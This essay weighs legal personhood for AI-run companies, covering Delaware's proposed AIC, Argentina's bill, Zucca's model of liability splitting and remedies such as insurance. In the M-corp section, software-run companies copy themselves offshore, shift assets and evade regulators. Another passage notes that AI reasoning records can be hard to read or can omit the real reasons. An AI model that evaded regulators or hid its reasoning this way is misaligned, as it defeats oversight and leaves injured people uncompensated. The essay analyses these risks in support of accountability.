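When people incorporate a business, the law treats the company as a new person that can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. The company's assets are separate from its owners', so creditors normally can't take shareholders' houses to cover the company's debts, or the company's machines to cover a shareholder's. The company also continues to exist when its owners sell their shares or die.

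Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, quotes the leading English case on this separation. Aron Salomon sold his boot-making business to a company in which he held almost all the shares and his family held the rest. When the company failed, its liquidator wanted Salomon to pay its debts, but the House of Lords refused to make him do so. Lord Macnaghten, one of the judges, explained that the company was "a different person altogether" from its shareholders, even if the same people ran the same business and took the same profits.

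Limited liability makes it easier to raise money, because people will buy a few shares in a railway if a crash can cost them no more than the price of the shares. But it also moves some of the risk to outsiders, and not all of them can negotiate over it in advance. A bank that lends to a company with little money can charge more interest or ask the owner for a guarantee, while a pedestrian hit by the company's van had no chance to ask for anything.

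Watson argues that companies have been separate from human beings since the seventeenth century, when the directors of the English East India Company began to serve the shareholders' capital rather than the shareholders themselves. On this view, letting software run a company is less radical than it looks. The argument is fair about ownership, but management is different. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that identifiable people are still responsible for what a company does. Under Australian law, for example, a company's officers include anyone who takes part in its decision-making, not just its directors. A court could question or imprison the East India Company's directors, but a company run by software might have no such people.

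### The case for giving AI systems a similar status

Solum asked who would compensate the beneficiaries if a hypothetical AI trustee mismanaged their money, since a program has no savings. He proposed insurance, which ought to cost less than a human trustee's if the program made fewer mistakes.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for any damage they caused. This would have left out most of today's AI agents. Kurki (2019), in *A Theory of Legal Personhood*, defines a robot as a mechanical entity that can interact directly with the physical world, which excludes software such as a stock market "robot trader". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, the Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 Parliament itself said that AI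 systems did not need legal personality.

More recent supporters care less about what AI systems are than about what would be convenient. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. For instance, an AI agent could have a duty to honour its contracts, and something to lose if it broke them, without having a right to free speech.

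Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a legal identity gives injured people "a defined target" for damages and makes an AI agent's conduct traceable. They also warn that autonomous businesses will move offshore, beyond any court's reach, if the United States offers them no home. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Nay had argued in 2023 that several states' existing laws did not clearly stop an AI agent from running a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern, whom Watson discusses, reached a similar conclusion in 2015 from the flexibility of American business law.

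Having a defined target to sue helps injured people only if that target can pay. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is its own legal person. After an accident, the manufacturer could say that the car should pay, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. The paper adds that AI systems can take part in commerce without any new kind of personhood.

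Putting an AI system into its own company could be worse than an empty formality, because it could shield the business that uses the system from liability. Suppose the electricity company had put its debt-collecting AI agent into a separate AI company and hired that company to manage disconnections. Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs, but generally not for those of independent contractors. The dead man's daughter might then have a claim against an AI company with only a few thousand dollars, and a much harder case against the electricity company, even though the same software had done the same thing.

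The warning about businesses moving offshore is plausible for honest firms that want legal certainty, but less so for firms that want to escape the courts, because those firms have no reason to apply for supervision in Delaware.

### Where legislation stands

No AI system is a legal person yet, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. Delaware and Argentina are each considering a form of company that AI agents could run.

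Delaware matters because more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial that ends after 30 months. An existing Delaware organisation would apply to a committee and become the AIC's only member. It would have to prove that both it and the AIC had adequate capital, and swear that it could shut the AI agent down. It would remain subject to the state's criminal and consumer protection laws.

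The member would not have to pay the AIC's debts unless it failed to fund the company properly or used it for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. Spotlight Delaware describes this protection as the incentive to take part. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say the member could be a person, but the June draft does not let individuals apply. The member would therefore usually have limited liability of its own, which would give the people behind it a second layer of protection from the AIC's debts.

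Outsiders would also find the supervision hard to judge, because the committee would have to keep the records it received confidential and its decisions would be exempt from review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) notes that the plan's public advocates are the official who would run it and the founder of the firm helping to build it. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan on 26 October. According to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026), the plan was still a draft in mid-November, and nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly.

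Argentina's president, Javier Milei, submitted a broader bill in May, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). It would create "non-human corporations" that need no human shareholders. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, found that even the most autonomous type would need a human representative to sign certain documents and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the obligations the corporation takes on when it is set up. Critics in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) still say the bill would turn the country into a laboratory of artificial impunity. The bill had not become law as of late September.

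Other legislators have taken the opposite approach, and at least four US states prohibit AI personhood. In California, a law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm on its own. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

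### Cheap creation and shared defects

The economic question about all these schemes is whether the people behind an AI company would still spend enough on safety. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank addresses it in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats AI personhood as a grant of separate assets and limited liability, and argues that AI systems upset the usual balance because owners can create new AI companies at almost no cost and many of these companies will run on the same underlying model.

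Suppose a firm with $2 million in capital uses AI agents to run 100 warehouses. Each warehouse has an independent 1% chance per year of a fire that does $1 million of damage to the neighbours, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. The firm's capital covers the damage from at most two fires. The chance of exactly one fire is about 37.0%, and the chance of two or more is about 26.4%, so the firm pays the neighbours an average of about $898,000 a year (0.370 × $1 million + 0.264 × $2 million). The neighbours bear the rest, about a tenth of the expected harm.

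The owner now divides the business into 100 companies, each with one warehouse and $20,000. The warehouses are no more dangerous, and the total capital is the same. But a company whose warehouse burns down can pay only $20,000, and the other 99 owe nothing. Expected compensation falls to $20,000 a year, and the neighbours bear 98% of the loss.

| Number of companies | Capital of each | Expected compensation if fires are independent | Expected compensation if one defect causes them all |
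|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000,000 | $898,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $1,000,000 | $790,000 | $20,000 |
| 10 | $200,000 | $191,000 | $20,000 |
| 20 | $100,000 | $98,000 | $20,000 |
| 100 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The owner still avoids about nine-tenths of the expected cost by putting five warehouses in each company instead of one. This fits Zucca's finding that entities with only a few units keep most of the liability shield.

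The split also changes what the owner is willing to spend on fire safety. A sprinkler system that costs $100,000 a year and halves the risk of fire at every warehouse would prevent $500,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. The single firm would buy it, because it would save about $414,000 in expected compensation. The owner of 100 separate companies would save only $10,000, so a purely selfish one would not buy it.

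Owners of ordinary businesses use this tactic too. Some taxi owners, for example, have set up a separate company for every one or two cabs. But each extra company used to need a human manager, and that cost roughly limited how finely an owner could divide a business. Using AI agents as managers largely removes this limit.

The last column of the table concerns Zucca's second feature. Suppose the warehouses' only risk is a hidden defect in the model running them, which has a 1% chance per year of starting a fire in all 100 at once. The expected harm is still $1 million a year, but it now consists of a 1% chance of $100 million. One large firm would pay its $2 million and fail, while the 100 small companies would pay the same total, $20,000 each, and also fail. Pooling capital helps when a few claims arise in a typical year, but not when they all arise together.

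The developer, unlike the warehouse owner, can repair a defect in the model, but Zucca argues that under current liability rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm such defects cause. He compares the developer to a bank that makes loans, bundles them and sells them to investors. Regulators require such a bank to keep at least 5% of the risk, so that it still has a stake in whether the borrowers repay. If a developer had to cover 5% of what the warehouse companies couldn't pay after the fires, it would owe $4.9 million and the neighbours would still be $93.1 million short. Zucca concludes that the developer would take efficient care only if it bore nearly all of that unpaid loss, or all of the harm if nobody could observe how much safety work it had done. Investors who buy bundled loans can demand a lower price if the loans look bad, but the neighbours of a warehouse never agreed to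 take the risk.

Zucca's third point is about how regulators would set capital requirements. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. If the shared defect had a 0.4% chance of starting the fires, a rule like this would require no capital against it, even though the expected harm would be $400,000 a year. A developer that cut the chance from 0.4% to 0.1% would prevent $300,000 of that harm but gain nothing under the rule.

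These calculations assume that owners and developers care only about money. Many also care about their reputation, and a developer whose model burned down 100 warehouses would lose customers whatever the courts decided. But an owner who can quickly start again under new names has much less of a reputation to protect.

Delaware's trial would provide little evidence about either problem. Each new use of an AI agent would need its own application and the committee's approval, so nobody could create AICs by the hundred. A defect with a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster has a better than 97% chance of causing none in 30 months. Even a very successful trial could therefore be a poor guide to a permanent law that let anyone form an AIC online.

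### Companies that copy themselves

Zucca's owner is a human who divides a business to save money. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) worry about what happens when software makes that decision. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. They distinguish natural persons, whose rights come from what they are, from juristic persons such as companies, whose rights are a practical convenience. They oppose both kinds of status for AI systems. Their case against natural personhood rests on consciousness and moral status, but their case against juristic personhood would hold even if everyone agreed that the software felt nothing.

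Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, argues that companies have built up many person-like rights, including the right to spend money on elections, and that an AI system running a company "inherits all those rights too". This is not strictly true, because the rights belong to the company, and a chief executive doesn't acquire them by taking the job. But whoever runs a company decides how to use its rights, so if no human supervises the AI system, the difference may not matter much to voters. Hoel adds that AI systems, unlike companies, are easy to mistake for people and can argue for their own rights.

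The paper calls companies run by software "machine corporations", or M-corps. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes the paper's main scenario. Thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already allows organisations that run on blockchain software, and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the whole group files court challenges, moves any assets the regulators could reach to sister companies, and sets up new companies to hold them.

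*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI-run companies pose no special problem of control, because a state can dissolve the companies it creates. This argument works well for one company in its home state but is weaker in this scenario. A court in Delaware can't dissolve a Marshall Islands company, and closing one M-corp would leave the money with its sister companies.

Criminals have long used networks of shell companies, but these networks need people to sign papers and open accounts. Investigators can question those people, offer them immunity or frighten them into confessing. A network of M-corps can run without people, which would leave investigators without these witnesses.

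Hoel and Aguirre also argue that M-corps would break the law more readily. People running a company who consider a crime must weigh the profit against both a fine and the risk of prison, whereas an M-corp faces only a fine or dissolution. This difference is small for large companies, whose executives rarely go to prison after fatal accidents. Prosecutors would also have trouble proving an M-corp's intentions. The evidence could be spread over millions of documents recording the software's reasoning, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read. The difficulty is mostly the volume of evidence, since prosecutors would at least have a record, which they don't have of a director's thoughts. But an AI system's written reasoning can omit the actual reasons for its decisions.

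State bans on AI personhood would not help against M-corps, because an M-corp is legally an ordinary company run by software. Markovic notes that Hoel and Aguirre are arguing for one side, and that the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, whom they cite, think giving AI systems some rights could make humans safer.

### Two legal cases against AI personality

Jason Allen and Florian Gamper hold that liability for AI systems must ultimately rest with natural or legal persons, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They reject both legal personality for AI systems and the view that these systems are mere tools. In their view, the kind of liability should depend on how transparent and predictable a system is and how closely people supervise it, with responses ranging from ordinary negligence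 through strict liability to a ban. A hospital program that explains each suggestion to a doctor would presumably fall near ordinary negligence, and an opaque trading agent that runs unattended for months near a ban.

This is a sensible way to match rules to risks, but the requirement of a natural or legal person doesn't exclude Delaware's proposal. An AIC would be a legal person, so liability could attach to it alone. But it would violate Allen and Gamper's other condition, that responsibility stay tied to human control.

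Adrian McCullagh starts from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. He argues that "AI agent" is a technical label, not a legal description (Legal Theory Blog, *McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026). Because AI systems have no legal personality, they can't give legal assent, hold property, act as trustees or bear responsibility in their own right. This is correct about present law, and it is a useful warning against inferring legal status from the word "agent". But it is a weak argument against changing the law, since companies couldn't hold property either until the law allowed it.

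McCullagh's more original point is about hacked AI systems. Suppose a criminal takes over an electricity company's AI agent and uses it to cut off power to 500 homes. The criminal is liable but has vanished. The company and the developer are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk. Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, but usually only if the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that did the harm. After a hack, exclusive control may be impossible to prove. McCullagh concludes that the victims face a gap in the law, and supports considering strict liability or compulsory insurance to close it. Making the AI agent a legal person would close the gap only if the agent had money to compensate them.

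*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Pasquale 2024) accepts the comparison between AI systems and companies but uses it to argue against AI rights. It argues that corporate rights have mainly helped the owners of capital weaken the rights of workers, consumers and voters, and that robot rights would do the same. This account is one-sided, because corporate personhood also lets an injured customer sue one company instead of ten thousand shareholders. But the warning about who would benefit is fair, since an AI company's liability shield protects its owners, not the software.

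### Comparing the remedies

Most of these writers want more than one safeguard. The safeguards address different failures, as the warehouses show.

| Remedy | If the owner splits the business into 100 companies | If one defect burns all 100 warehouses | How people might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital for each company | Helps only if the minimum is close to the harm one fire can do | The same | Setting the minimum by a solvency standard that ignores rare events |
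| Joint liability for companies under common control | Restores expected compensation from $20,000 to $898,000 | No improvement | Hiding who controls them |
| Compulsory insurance | Pays in full, up to the policy limits | Pays in full only if the insurers can find $100 million at once | Excluding shared failures from the policy |
| Strict liability for the developer | Pays if a defect in the model caused the fire | Pays as far as the developer's assets allow | Releasing the model through a company with no assets |
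| A named human in control | Adds little money | Adds little money | Paying someone poor to take the role |

Requiring each company to hold enough capital to cover its own liability is expensive. Each of the 100 warehouse companies would need $1 million to cover its one possible fire, or $100 million altogether, against an expected loss of $1 million a year. A single firm that owned all the warehouses could cover independent fires in almost every year with $4 million. This is a strong reason to prefer Zucca's first remedy, which adds up the liability of all the companies that one owner controls. But that remedy depends on finding the owner, and the M-corps in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario may not have one.

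Insurance pools money without pooling ownership. An insurer that covered all 100 warehouses against independent fires would receive about one claim in an average year, and more than four only about once in 300 years. Against a shared defect, the same insurer might collect premiums for decades and then owe $100 million in a day. John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller, whose work Watson summarises, would require self-driving companies to carry liability insurance and would hold the company liable rather than the outside firm that supplied its AI. This makes sense where the company's own choices create the danger, for example if it stores fireworks next to a school. It works badly for Zucca's shared defects, which only the supplier can prevent. Insurers could partly correct this by charging more to companies that use a dangerous model, since its developer would then lose customers. To do so, they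 would have to identify the dangerous models before a fire occurred.

Strict liability reduces what a victim has to prove, but it doesn't increase the money available for compensation. A victim who sues a company with $20,000 may recover the money more quickly, but still can't get more than $20,000. List proposes making owners or operators strictly liable when a system isn't fit to be held responsible. This works only if they can't avoid paying by using a company without assets, or if they must also carry insurance. A large developer held strictly liable would have both the money to compensate victims and the people to repair the model. Strict liability would also fill most of McCullagh's gap for the victims of hacking, because they would no longer have to show whose carelessness let the hacker in. It does less for open models that thousands of people have modified, because the original developer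 may have no assets left and no way to repair the copies.

None of these financial remedies gives regulators a person they can reach at any hour when an AI company is doing harm. Hoel and Aguirre would require each company to have a known person who is truly in charge and answers for its conduct. They would also set up a national register linking every AI agent to a human supervisor, with an identifier like a number plate. They admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to be the accountable human, or how far one country can restrict companies formed in another.

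The Australian definition of an officer suggests part of an answer to the first problem, because it depends on who takes part in decisions rather than who is named on the form. A court could use such a test to identify the person who set up a thousand companies and collects their profits, even if a student signed for them all. But if the software really did make all the decisions, nobody would meet the test. To prevent that, the law would have to require that a person have the knowledge and technical means to stop the AI agent, and make it an offence for that person not to use them. Delaware's draft requires the ability to stop the agent, but places this requirement on the organisation that owns the AIC, which might itself be run by software.
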